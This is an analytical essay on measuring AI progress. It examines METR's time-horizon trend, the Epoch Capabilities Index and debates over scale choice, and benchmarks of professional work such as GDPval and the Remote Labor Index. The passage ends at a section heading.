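Adding longer tasks helps narrow the uncertainty in time horizon estimates. In version 1.1, METR increased the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31, which lowered the top of Opus 4.5's interval from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. But METR had measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks, compared with six of the original 14, and the other times were estimates.

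Measuring them all would be expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, a LessWrong post, estimates the cost of adding 50 tasks of 32 hours each, with two people attempting every task. This would take at least 3,200 hours of specialist work and could easily cost more than a million dollars, not including task design.

METR's November 2026 update added tasks that would take people far longer than those in the earlier set. Public models reached horizons of up to 27 hours on the new tasks with checkable answers, and Kinniment and colleagues put the doubling time at about 3.6 months. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that most of the human times in the new set are estimates. The title overstates the result, since 27 hours is less than three and a half eight-hour days and a model with that horizon fails half the tasks of that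 length.

The longest time horizon rose from one hour to 27 hours between March 2025 and November 2026, doubling about every four months. At the original rate of one doubling every seven months, it would have reached only about seven hours. The first and last measurements come from different tasks, but only a very large error in the human times could explain the difference between 7 and 27 hours.

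### The people who set the times

METR's testers are professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years of relevant experience on average. Most attended one of the world's top 100 universities. They are much better qualified than the crowd workers who set the GLUE baseline, but Kwa notes that top engineers, such as those at AI companies, would be faster. If METR used faster testers, the same tasks would count as shorter and every model's horizon would fall.

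The testers also start each task with no knowledge of the project. An engineer who wrote a program may need ten minutes to fix a bug that takes a newcomer two hours. METR therefore recommends thinking of a two-hour task as two hours' work for a new employee or a freelancer. A model with an eight-hour horizon can't necessarily do what an experienced employee does in a day.

Incentives can also affect the times. METR asks people to finish as quickly as possible, but a contractor paid by the hour has little reason to hurry. Slow work makes tasks look longer than they are, which makes models look better. A bonus for speed would help but might encourage careless work. A contractor who loses nothing by giving up may also abandon a hard task that an employee would have to finish.

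Leaving out failed attempts has the opposite effect. METR uses only the times of people who succeeded, which is simple but can make a task look too short. If one person finishes in two hours and another gives up after six, METR records two hours, although the second attempt suggests that the task often takes longer. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data and found that taking failures into account raises models' horizons by 28% to 47%. Kwa defends the choice, arguing that people often failed for reasons that had little to do with the task's difficulty.

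Other reasonable choices matter less. Using the ordinary average of the successful times instead of the geometric mean would make them about 25% longer. ErnestScribbler also tested a much larger error, in which the human times are systematically wrong by as much as individuals typically differ. That would raise or lower horizons by a factor of 2.3.

In all of ErnestScribbler's variations, the doubling time changed by less than 10%. An error that affects all human times equally cancels out of the rate, while an error that affects only the longest tasks doesn't. Suppose a series of models goes from a horizon of 1 hour to 10 hours in a year:

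| Error in the human times | True horizons | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 hour and 10 hours | 3.6 months |
| All times are twice as long as they should be | 30 minutes and 5 hours | 3.6 months |
| Only the longest times are twice as long as they should be | 1 hour and 5 hours | 5.2 months |

Kwa argues that even errors that vary with task length would have little effect on the doubling time, because METR's longest tasks are about 10,000 times as long as its shortest. But Kwa also cites a colleague, Tom Cunningham, who cautions that most of the longest tasks have only estimated times, so a systematic error in those estimates could mislead METR about how much progress sped up in 2025. The wide range supports the trend since 2019 well, because a 10,000-fold range spans more than 13 doublings and a twofold error amounts to only one. It gives less support to the trend since 2024, which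 covers fewer doublings and depends more on the longest tasks.

ErnestScribbler points to another possible bias, which outsiders can't test without more data from METR. If METR gave the hardest tasks to its most skilled people, those tasks would look too short relative to the easy ones, and true horizons would have grown faster than the published ones.

### Human reliability at each length

METR's human times don't account for how often people fail, so a model's success rate is usually compared with an assumed human rate of 100%. People probably fail more often on longer tasks. If skilled people given the same instructions completed 60% of eight-hour tasks and a model completed 50%, the model would be almost as reliable as they are at that length, but it would look only half as reliable when compared with 100%.

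A fairer comparison would plot the success rates of both people and models against task length. The most useful figure might then be the length up to which a model is at least as reliable as a person. That length could be much longer or much shorter than the 50% horizon. If people complete 95% of ten-minute tasks and a model completes 85%, the model is less reliable at that length, even if it matches people on eight-hour tasks.

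This argument is strongest for long tasks, on which even good engineers often fail, but it depends on measuring human failures fairly. If the people tested gave up because of a software problem or a lack of time, their measured success rate would be too low, and the models would look better by comparison than they should. Employees can also ask a colleague for help or return to a problem the next day, so even a fair test of freelancers working alone may underestimate how reliable people are at work.

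METR's November update compares models with people more directly. On its coding and optimization tasks, the models usually matched or beat the skilled people who tried them. This result doesn't depend on where a fitted curve crosses 50%, but it covers only the kinds of work METR tested.

### Unrealistic tasks and uneven abilities

Transformer's *Against the METR graph* objects to the common interpretation that AI will soon be able to replace a large share of office workers. METR's tasks are too unlike real jobs to support that conclusion. Most have clear instructions and a result that a program can check, while real work often involves other people, vague goals and judgments about quality.

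METR accepts much of this criticism. Its original study found that models did worse on messier tasks, and later work found that their performance dropped substantially when people judged the whole result instead of relying on an automatic test. Kwa adds that any task with automatic scoring resembles the exercises companies use to train their models, so it is hard to build one that doesn't overestimate performance in real work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that horizons for real work inside OpenAI and Google are far shorter than extrapolations from METR's data. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports weaker results on tasks that require judgment.

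The criticism applies more to the level of the horizons than to their rate of growth. If messiness always cut horizons to a tenth of their measured length, they would still double at the same pace. But messiness may be cutting horizons by a growing proportion as companies train their models on checkable tasks, in which case METR's trend would overstate progress in ordinary work. To find out, researchers would need to measure the same models on both checkable and messy tasks over time.

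Horizons also vary widely between domains. Kwa reports that they are about as long in mathematics as in software, but 40 to 100 times shorter for computer tasks that require reading the screen, partly because models have poor vision. He puts Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes. METR still found similar exponential trends in other domains.

If two domains improve at the same rate, the difference in their levels can be converted into a delay. A time horizon 40 to 100 times shorter than the one for software is 5.3 to 6.6 doublings behind. At 3.6 months per doubling, models would take about 19 to 24 months to reach today's software horizon in the weaker domain. At seven months per doubling, they would take just over three to almost four years. Both estimates assume that the weaker domain improves as fast as software, but a lack of training data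 or of reliable robots could slow it down.

In some domains the method works badly or not at all, because the time people need for a task predicts a model's success poorly or not at all. Nguyen and Fithian cite studies that found only a weak relationship between the two in video understanding and across a wide range of economically useful tasks. On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid freelance programming jobs, OpenAI found that a job's price didn't correlate with the models' success rate, although price should be a fair guide to how long the work takes. Kwa says he still doesn't know why.

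On METR's own software tasks, the relationship between how long a task takes people and how difficult it is for models is strong overall. Nguyen and Fithian found one exception among tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes, where longer tasks are hardly more difficult for models. This raises doubts about whether the logarithm of human time is the right scale. They also warn that tasks longer than those in the current set may not follow the same pattern.

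### Exponential growth or an S-curve

A February 2026 paper challenged the exponential trend by fitting an S-curve to METR's data, and concluded that the point of fastest growth had already passed. METR's original study found that an exponential fitted much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. METR rejects an S-curve because it has seen no sign of slowing. The early part of an S-curve looks like an exponential, so tiny differences in the data can produce completely different predictions of where the curve will level off.

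The S-curve prediction can now be compared with later results. On a symmetrical S-curve, the value at the turning point is half the final maximum, so it can't double again after that point. The longest horizon in METR's January release was 5.3 hours, for Opus 4.5. If the turning point had already passed and Opus 4.5 was close to the curve, horizons could never go much above 11 hours.

Opus 4.6's horizon of 12 hours was slightly above this limit, but its interval extended down to 5.3 hours, so the prediction could still have been right. The November figure of 27 hours is much stronger evidence against the prediction. It comes from new tasks whose human times are mostly estimates, but those estimates would have to be about two and a half times too long for the true horizon to be 11 hours.

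The turning point had therefore almost certainly not passed by February 2026. This doesn't prove that growth will stay exponential, because an approaching turning point is hard to detect for the same reason that an S-curve's maximum is hard to estimate. Jonas Moss, whose analysis Nguyen and Fithian cite, argues that METR's data aren't enough to distinguish between possible trajectories.

*METR time horizons now 10x year*, a LessWrong post about the January release, predicts that progress will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of computing power. The post attributes part of the recent speed to this kind of training, which rewards a model for correct results. Companies could increase their spending on it very quickly while it was still a small part of their budgets. The slowdown had not appeared by November, when METR's doubling time was 3.6 months.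 That is equivalent to growth of 10 times a year, the same pace as in the post's title.

Others expect horizons to grow faster than exponentially. One argument, which Kwa finds persuasive, is that an AI that could do everything people can do would have an infinite time horizon, which steady doubling would never reach. Forecasts then depend on when the acceleration would start and how strong it would be. In the AI Futures Project's forecasting model, changing its assumed strength can move the arrival of an AI that fully automates coding from 2028 to 2050.

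An early test went against a strong version of this view. Commenting on tdo's post in August 2025, one LessWrong user noted that the accelerating curve in *AI 2027*, the group's best-known scenario, implied an 80% horizon of four hours by the end of that year. GPT-5's 80% horizon was 25 minutes. Opus 4.5, released that November, had a 50% horizon of about five hours, so its 80% horizon could have been as long as four hours only if its success rate fell far more steeply with task length than GPT-5's did.

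### Cotra's forecast and its revision

In January, Cotra forecast a 24-hour horizon by December 2026, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40. Cotra started from the long-run trend, which implied somewhat less than 20 hours, and raised the figure because recent progress might have been faster.

Cotra revised the forecast on March 5, after METR had measured Opus 4.6. With ten months left in the year, Cotra no longer thought it plausible that AI would still fail half of all 24-hour tasks at the end of it. Cotra's new estimate was a time horizon of more than 100 hours on the kinds of software tasks METR uses, though it might no longer be possible to measure.

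The 12-hour figure was too uncertain to justify the revision alone, so Cotra also relied on other evidence. Opus 4.6 had solved most of the longest software tasks at least once. AI agents had also written a web browser and a C compiler, a program that translates code into instructions a computer can run. Such projects would take a person weeks or months, but their unusually precise goals make them easier for AI than METR's tasks of the same length.

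The November result of 27 hours is close to Cotra's original median and well below the revised estimate. The revision may still have been right, because the new tasks are harder than the ones Cotra had in mind. But the result does show the risk of adjusting a forecast because of one very uncertain measurement, even when other evidence supports the change.

The original paper's long-run trend reached a horizon of one month, or 167 working hours, in 2030. From 27 hours in November 2026, the horizon would reach that length by the middle of 2028 if it doubled every seven months, or by about September 2027 if it doubled every 3.6 months. A month-long horizon would therefore arrive well before 2030 unless growth fell below its old pace.

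The meaning of a month-long horizon is less clear. All of METR's tasks are self-contained, while people usually do month-long projects with colleagues and get feedback along the way. Kwa points out that none of METR's tasks have a model work with a person over several rounds. An AI with a three-year horizon might therefore be able to replace an employee who has a manager, or one who works completely alone, and the current tests can't show which.

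Cotra doubts that many very long tasks are single tasks. Nobody could usefully divide an hour of debugging among several people, because each step depends on the one before. A month of programming is easier to divide, and a project that would take one person years almost always consists of smaller parts. If every long project could be divided this way, an AI that could reliably do 80-hour tasks could make progress on a project of any size, with some copies planning the work and others carrying it out.

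Cotra thinks this probably won't work fully, because people on a large project rely on a shared understanding that is hard to write down. Dividing a six-month project precisely enough for workers who lack that understanding might take two months. Cunningham has suggested measuring a task's difficulty by how long it would take a large team rather than one person. On that scale, a project that takes one person a year would count as fairly short if it divides neatly among many people.

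## The Epoch Capabilities Index and the choice of scale

METR's time horizon has no ceiling, but it requires long, costly tasks and covers little beyond software. The Epoch Capabilities Index avoids a ceiling at lower cost by combining models' scores on dozens of existing benchmarks into one number for each model. By September 2026 the best score was rising by about 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning training. Epoch AI, which publishes the index, calls this an acceleration. Critics reply that a point may not mean the same thing across the scale.

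### How the index joins benchmarks

Ho and colleagues, who developed the method, use the logistic formula from the first section to link every model's score to every benchmark:

score(m, b) = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b))

For a model m and a benchmark b, C_m is the model's capability, which becomes its value on the index. D_b and α_b are the benchmark's difficulty and slope, and σ is the logistic function.

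Solving the equation for the distance between capability and difficulty gives

C_m − D_b = ln(score / (1 − score)) / α_b.

On a benchmark with α = 1, a model that scores 88% is about 2 units above the benchmark's difficulty, and a model that scores 27% is about 1 unit below it. The two models are about 3 units apart. If α were 2, the same scores would put them 1.5 units apart.

A harder benchmark extends the scale. Suppose the 88% model scores 12% on a second test with the same slope. That test's difficulty is then 2 units above the model. If a newer model scores 73% on the second test, it is 1 unit above the test, 3 units above the 88% model and 6 units above the 27% model. Neither test alone could measure the 6-unit gap, because the newer model would score over 99% on the first test and the 27% model would score under 1% on the second.

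The index can therefore remain useful after individual benchmarks saturate, which Epoch AI says tends to happen within one to three years. Models scored on both an old benchmark and a new one connect the two, and the method needs enough of these connections to work. Ho and colleagues started with 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, or about a fifth of the possible combinations. Epoch AI's *Methodology* now requires at least four scores between 10% and 90% for each model, because scores near 0% or 100% give little information about capability.

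On the same page, ARC-AGI and WeirdML, a benchmark on which models write machine learning code, have the same estimated difficulty but different slopes. A model needs about 35 more index points to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, but only about 13 on ARC-AGI, so WeirdML is useful for comparing a wider range of models.

The index's zero point and unit size are arbitrary. Adding 10 to every capability and difficulty would not change the predicted scores, nor would doubling every capability and difficulty while halving the slopes. Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. On the original scale of Ho and colleagues, GPT-5 was at 2.65. Because the zero point is arbitrary, ratios between index values are meaningless, and scores of 150 and 130 do not mean that GPT-5 is 15% more capable than Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

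The index also has no human baseline. It uses only models' scores, so a value of 150 could be far above or far below the average person's. Someone could add human scores to the equation, as the blog post on human expertise in the first section did, but one number would probably describe people and models together less well than models alone. Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, but the tasks people find hard differ from those models find hard, as the tests of counting and logical deduction in *Humanity's First Exam* showed.

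Even among models, a single number doesn't capture differences in performance across types of task. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than their index values predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, and worse on GeoBench, a test that uses images. Google's models tended to show the opposite pattern. The equation still predicted most scores fairly well, especially on benchmarks with plenty of data.

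### Epoch AI's test for acceleration

Ho and colleagues looked for an acceleration by fitting a line with one bend to the record scores. The bend came in April 2024, and the slope after it was 1.95 times as steep, just under the twofold increase they required to report an acceleration. In simulated data with no acceleration, the method falsely reported one 38% of the time on average.

In April 2026, Epoch AI published a stronger test, which compared how well different curves predicted later results. It used four measures of progress:

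- the Epoch Capabilities Index
- the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon
- an index built from several mathematics benchmarks
- an index built from results on the second version of WeirdML

Researchers fitted eight curves to each measure. The simplest was a straight line, which represents constant progress. Another used two lines, one for reasoning models and one for other models, and a third was a line that could bend once. Four curves bent upward at various rates, and the last, a hyperbola, rose to infinity at a finite date.

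The researchers fitted each curve to only the early data and compared its predictions with the results of the next six months. They then added one data point, refitted the curve and repeated the comparison. This procedure penalizes curves that fit past data closely but predict badly, which is often the case. The researchers chose six months as the main test in advance, and their conclusions held across four ways of preparing the data.

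Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. The two separate lines gave the best predictions across those three. Reasoning models started with a jump in performance and then improved about two to three times as fast as the others. On each measure, however, several of the upward curves predicted about as well, so the study can't show whether progress sped up once or is still speeding up.

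On WeirdML, a single straight line predicted best. Epoch AI suggests this is because models get only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and companies have not focused on those conditions in recent training. But WeirdML has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so the test could easily have missed a change.

Epoch AI cautions that the three measures that show an acceleration mostly cover mathematics and programming. Computers can check answers in these fields automatically, so the fields suit reinforcement learning, and companies have deliberately tried to improve their models in them. Progress may not have sped up as much on tasks that are harder to check. The general index also shares some benchmarks with the mathematics index, so the agreement among the three measures is weaker evidence than three independent results would be.

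### The latest values

Epoch AI updated the trend with data from September 1, 2026. The table shows some of the models that held the record when they came out.

| Model | Release | Index value | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | 120.8–130.1 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 128.8 | 124.2–130.7 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 140.9–143.7 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | Fixed |
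| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 155.1 | 153.0–157.2 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.7 | 159.0–164.9 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 159.3–165.8 |

GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are all within 1.5 points of Claude Fable 5, so the order of the top four is uncertain. The newest models in the data came out in mid-August. The trend reaches about 169 in early December, and the 90% range for a new record at that date is 165 to 175.

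The trend for reasoning models starts in September 2024, when OpenAI released the first ones, but Ho and colleagues put the bend in April. The initial jump probably explains the difference. The line for reasoning models starts almost 5 points above the other line, and the two would cross in about February 2024 if extended backward. A method that requires the lines to meet will therefore tend to put the bend months before the first reasoning model.

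### Why a rate needs an interval scale

A rate of progress is the difference between two scores divided by the time between them. Comparing rates makes sense only on an interval scale, where equal differences in the number mean equal differences in the thing measured. Celsius is an interval scale because going from 10 to 20 degrees is the same increase as going from 20 to 30. A scale that only ranks things, such as finishing places in a race, doesn't show how large the gaps are.

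Epoch AI's *FAQ* describes the index as linear, so that in theory a rise from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as a rise from 140 to 150. It adds that other things people care about may not be linear in index points. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, rejects the claim that the index is linear and argues that no existing measure of AI is an interval scale of capability. Lizka Vaintrob's earlier *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* makes a similar argument about ordinary benchmark scores.

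Made-up numbers can illustrate the objection. Suppose the best model's score rises by one unit a year. The second and third rows show the scores rescaled without changing their order.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Apparent trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original score | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Steady |
| Square of the score | 1 | 4 | 9 | 16 | Speeding up |
| Square root of the score | 1 | 1.4 | 1.7 | 2 | Slowing down |

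All three rows rank the four models the same way. If the scores only rank models, no row is more correct than the others, and the question of whether progress is speeding up has no answer.

### The choice of curve

The logistic function determines the intervals on the index. Suppose successive models score 50%, 73%, 88% and 95% on a benchmark. Under the logistic function, these are equal gains in capability. If scores rose in a straight line with capability until they reached 100%, the gains would be in the ratio 23 to 15 to 7, and progress would appear to slow sharply.

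Ho and colleagues fitted both the straight line and the logistic curve, then tested their predictions on scores they had held back. The straight line explained 87% of the variation in scores and the logistic curve explained 86%, so the data don't favor the logistic curve.

Lewis considers this a fairly minor problem because changing the curve mostly alters small details. Index values correlate so closely with models' ranks (about 0.97) that a graph of ranks looks much like a graph of the index. Most models also have at least some benchmark scores in the middle range, where the logistic curve is nearly straight.

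Another difficulty is that benchmarks have different slopes, so a gain of 5 index points multiplies a model's odds of success by about 1.5 on WeirdML and by about 2.9 on ARC-AGI. If every benchmark had the same slope, a one-point gain would always multiply the odds by the same amount, much as a 100-point lead in chess ratings means the same odds against any opponent. The index would then be an interval scale, but only for answering benchmark questions. Lewis points out that doubling the odds of answering mathematics questions correctly isn't the same as being twice as good at mathematics.

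### How benchmark designers affect the trend

Lewis's more serious objection is that benchmark designers influence the trend. They want tests that separate the current best models, so the tests and the models develop together. If progress in AI slowed but designers built new tests that picked up smaller and smaller differences between models, an index built from those tests could keep rising in a straight line.

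In principle, the equation can tell these cases apart because it estimates a separate slope for each benchmark. This works only if all benchmarks follow the same curve, differing only in difficulty and slope. Real benchmarks follow that curve only roughly. If each benchmark's curve could have its own shape, the data would show the order of the models but not the distances between them.

This matters for the apparent acceleration of 2024, because the tests changed at about the same time as the models. Many of the new benchmarks tested mathematics, programming and multi-step reasoning, which reasoning models do best. Lewis finds that benchmarks from 2024 onward are about 1.5 times as steep, on average, as earlier ones. WeirdML has a shallow slope and showed no acceleration, which fits this explanation as well as it fits Epoch AI's.

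Lewis suspects a similar distortion in METR's time horizon, so the 40% acceleration in October 2024 that Epoch AI also found there may not be independent confirmation. About a quarter of METR's tasks are very short software actions from a separate collection. Success on longer tasks may depend more sharply on ability, because a long task requires many short steps to go right in a row. The time horizon trend steepened at about the time models had mastered the short actions and were moving on to the longer tasks.

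Lewis says this evidence is far from conclusive. The steeper slopes of newer benchmarks don't automatically inflate the index, since the equation allows for them. Ho and colleagues recalculated the trend 100 times, each time leaving out some benchmarks at random. The yearly gain was between 0.43 and 0.64 units in 95% of the trials, compared with 0.55 for the full set. A few unusual benchmarks are therefore unlikely to explain the overall rise, but most of the newer ones could still share a bias.

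Vaintrob also doubts that such distortions cancel out, and suggests that 20 benchmarks with the same trend may amount to only about three independent pieces of evidence. The weighting is partly arbitrary too. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would almost double its influence without changing any questions or answers.

### A straight line and an exponential

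The index rises in a nearly straight line, while METR's time horizon grows exponentially. Lewis argues that the two graphs show essentially the same trend on different axes, though readers may expect steady improvement from the first and explosive change from the second.

Ho and colleagues found a close relationship between the two measures (R² = 0.85, where 1 would be a perfect fit). On their original scale, with the horizon in minutes, it is

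time horizon = exp(3.69 × C − 4.58).

The time horizon grows exponentially with capability, so if capability rises by the same amount each year, the time horizon is multiplied by the same factor each year. At 0.55 units a year, that factor is about 7.6, so the time horizon doubles roughly every four months.

The next table combines index values from September with METR's time horizons. The horizons for the two Opus models are the ones Lewis gives, and METR's January estimate for Opus 4.5 was slightly higher. The last column shows how many times a one-minute horizon would have to double to reach each model's horizon.

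| Model | Index value | Time horizon, in minutes | Doublings from one minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 126.2 | 3.5 | 1.8 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 141.8 | 60 | 5.9 |
| o3 | 147.1 | 121 | 6.9 |
| GPT-5 | 150.0 | 214 | 7.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 150.0 | 293 | 8.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 155.0 | 719 | 9.5 |

The index rises by a little under 4 points for each doubling in the last column. Epoch AI put the figure at about 5 points when it launched the index.

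The choice of scale changes how large each advance looks. Between Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, the time horizon rose by about 430 minutes, which is more than the entire horizon of Opus 4.5. If capability were proportional to the time horizon, this one update, released two and a half months later, would have been a bigger advance than all earlier progress in AI combined. Lewis finds that implausible and takes it as a reason not to treat time horizons as a direct measure of capability. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, the same update added 5 points, compared with 24 points from GPT-4 to Opus 4.5.

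The close match partly results from the method. METR fits nearly the same equation as Epoch AI, with the logarithm of the time horizon in place of capability. Lewis shows that the plain percentage of METR's tasks a model completes would give a similar picture. Each additional 6 percentage points corresponds to about one doubling of the time horizon.

Lewis also suggests that the exponential trend may come from how long people take on tasks. As a task gets harder for someone, the time they need tends to multiply instead of rising by a fixed amount. A child may take a minute over a multiplication that an adult remembers instantly, and the adult may need weeks with textbooks to answer an exam question that a doctoral student finishes in an hour. If human times behave this way, steady gains in a model's ability would produce exponential growth in its time horizon.

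### Two replies

One reply is that human time has a meaning outside the test. A two-hour task takes twice as long as a one-hour task, whatever other tasks METR chose, and equal steps on a logarithmic axis always multiply the length by the same factor. Vaintrob accepts much of this and names time horizons as an example of a measure with natural units. The claim that a model's horizon doubles every four months is about how much human work a task contains, and it can be wrong. The objection that some people work faster than others does not much weaken the claim, because a constant difference in speed leaves the doubling time unchanged.

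But human time is still a measure of tasks, and how it relates to anything else has to be checked separately. According to Lewis, time horizons rose from about one hour to about five during 2025 and early 2026, but software engineers did not become five times as productive. Over the same period, the effect of AI on their productivity in METR's studies went from roughly a 20% loss to a 20% gain, and the second figure has many caveats.

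The second reply is that a trend can predict dates without an interval scale, which is one whose units represent equal amounts of capability. Suppose the best score was 1, 2 and 3 in years 1, 2 and 3. If that trend continues, the score will reach a target of 5 in year 5. If we instead plot 2 to the power of the score, the values are 2, 4 and 8, and the target becomes 32. Continuing the doubling also gives year 5.

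The choice of scale still affects forecasts, because people usually extend whatever looks like a straight line. On the second scale, a straight line from 4 to 8 rises by 4 a year and doesn't reach 32 until year 9. The forecaster has to find out which pattern has continued in the past, for example with Epoch AI's six-month test. In a simpler version of that test, Ho and colleagues found that a straight line through the index up to September 2024 would have slightly underestimated the following year's progress, because reasoning models arrived just then.

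This second reply seems sound, but it supports a weaker claim than the one Epoch AI makes. A curve that predicts index values well is useful for forecasting even if a point on the index has no fixed meaning, but its accuracy doesn't show that capability itself is growing two or three times as fast.

Lewis doesn't think measurements of AI are limited to ranking either. People can often put the sizes of gaps in rough order, even for things they can't measure exactly. Nearly everyone would agree that the gap in democracy between the United States and North Korea is larger than the one between Iceland and the United States. Similarly, AI probably progressed more from GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.5 than from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, although nobody can say it progressed exactly 4.8 times as much.

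### Conclusions that survive rescaling

Some conclusions hold on every scale that keeps models in the same order. The examples in the table use Epoch AI's central estimates.

| Conclusion | Does it survive? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 is more capable than GPT-5 | Yes | It depends only on order |
| The step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was larger than the step from GPT-4 to o1 | Yes | The larger step contains the smaller one |
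| Kimi K3 came out about four months after the first model at its level | Yes | It compares dates |
| If the trend continues, the record will pass 170 in early January 2027 | Yes, if the trend is rescaled too | The line crosses the same level on the same date |
| Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 was a larger advance than GPT-4 to GPT-4o | No | It compares two separate gaps |
| Progress more than doubled in speed in 2024 | No | It compares gaps in different parts of the scale |

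Lags between companies are a useful measure that doesn't change when the scale is stretched or compressed. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, came out in July 2026 with an index value of 157.3. The first model to reach that level was GPT-5.4 Pro, four months earlier in March. The estimated lag does depend on the benchmarks in the index, since a set with more image tests or fewer programming tests could put the models in a different order.

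If people and models took the same test, rescaling the scores also leaves their order unchanged. A model that scores higher than a group of doctors will still be ahead after any rescaling, though the size of its lead may change.

Part of the jump at the start of the reasoning era does not depend on the choice of scale. o1-mini, released in September 2024, had an index value of 136.6. No model without reasoning training passed that value until GPT-4.5 came out in February 2025, more than five months later. This time lead is the same on any scale, although the intervals around the two models' values overlap.

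The later speedup is harder to establish because the two groups of models cover different parts of the scale. The records for models without reasoning training run from about 126 to 138, and those for reasoning models run from about 137 to 162. The ranges overlap too little to compare how long each group took to cover the same part of the scale. If a point above 137 represented a little less than half as much progress as a point below it, the two rates would be equal.

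Companies that trail the leaders could provide a test. If the scale exaggerates progress above 137, each company's progress should appear to speed up when its own models reach that level. If reasoning training really sped up progress, each company should progress faster once it adopts the training, even if its models are still well below 137.

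## Paid work and tasks of judgment, where scores rise from a low level

Most benchmarks used in the Epoch Capabilities Index have answers that a program can check. Much paid work has no answer key, so a client, manager or colleague decides whether the result is good enough. Tests of such work give very different estimates of the gap between AI and human performance, and researchers disagree about how fast the gap is shrinking.

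### Two tests built on professionals' work

Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues at OpenAI introduced the GDPval benchmark in September 2025. Its 1,320 tasks cover 44 occupations, and professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based them on their own work. A typical task, such as drafting a legal brief or a nursing care plan, takes an expert about seven hours. A grader from the same occupation compares the model's output with an expert's without knowing which is which, and picks the better one or declares a tie.

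Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues at the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI released the Remote Labor Index a month later. It has 240 projects that freelancers had already been paid to complete, including animation, architectural drawing, game development and data analysis. The average project took 29 hours, although half took less than 12. Evaluators compare the AI's files with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's files as finished work.

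| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Question for the judge | Which output is better? | Would a client accept this? |
| Score of a model exactly as good as the professionals | A little over 50% | About 100% |
| GPT-5 | 38.8% | 1.7% |
| Best score at release | 47.6% (Claude Opus 4.1) | 2.5% (Manus, an AI agent) |
| A later result | 83.0% (GPT-5.4, March 2026) | 3.75% (Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025) |

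These results all predate the GPT-6 models, so they explain the difference between the tests better than they describe AI in late 2026.

The difference comes partly from the scales. GDPval's headline score counts both wins and ties. If a tenth of comparisons are ties and the rest split evenly, a model as good as the experts scores 55%. On that assumption, GPT-5's 38.8% was about two-thirds of the way to parity. On the Remote Labor Index, parity is close to 100% because somebody paid for a human's work on every project. That slightly overstates human performance, since even accepted work can fail a second review, as METR's experiment with software maintainers showed.

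Preferring a piece of work is also different from accepting it. A grader can prefer a model's report to an expert's and still want changes to both, so GPT-5.4's score of 83% on GDPval doesn't mean that it could do 83% of the work in those occupations. Work that narrowly loses to an expert's may still be useful.

The projects on the Remote Labor Index are also longer and involve more kinds of files. Suppose a project has ten parts and a model does each one acceptably 70% of the time. If the parts are independent, the whole project is acceptable only

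0.7^10 ≈ 3%

of the time. Raising the figure for each part to 93% would bring the whole project to about 50%. This is the arithmetic that made abilities seem to emerge suddenly on BIG-bench, and it means that a score of 2.5% reveals very little about how soon models will do well.

Scores this low are also too coarse for measuring a rate of progress. The best of the first scores represents 6 of 240 projects, and Claude Opus 4.5's later score represents 9. With 6 successes, the true success rate could be from about 1% to 5%, so the rise could easily be chance. GDPval's scores were in the middle of the scale, where improvement is easier to see, and GPT-5.4's score was more than twice GPT-5's.

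### Office work and legal work in 2026

Epoch AI built a similar test from its own staff's work, described in *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026). The tasks include graphic design and planning research projects, and models have to gather context and use tools to complete them. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average of 65%. The score is the share of a grading rubric that a model meets, so a model could reach 65% without finishing any task to the standard of a human colleague.

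In February, Epoch AI researcher Anson Ho tried to automate parts of his own job, and the AI failed every task. Ho expected that to change by the end of the decade. Because the tasks and the scoring both changed, the apparently very fast progress from failing every task to meeting two-thirds of a rubric can't be used to calculate a rate.

Harvey, a company that makes AI tools for lawyers, built a benchmark of realistic legal tasks for AI agents. *“Unverifiable” tasks won’t stop AI progress* (Todd, 2026) reports that GPT-5.4 completed none of them in March 2026 and that GPT-6.2 completed about 16% by November. Part of the gain may come from a change in the test, because Todd links the two results to separate pages of the testing company Vals AI, and the earlier page is marked as version 1.

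A score of zero also leaves a model's starting ability unclear. If each legal task had 20 independent requirements and a model met each one 75% of the time, it would complete about 0.3% of the tasks and could easily score zero. At 91% per requirement, it would complete about 15%. Models may therefore have been fairly good at the separate parts of legal work in March, and may have improved less since then than the rise from 0% to 16% suggests. But if a document contains even one serious mistake, a law firm still needs a lawyer to find it.

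### Measuring judgment

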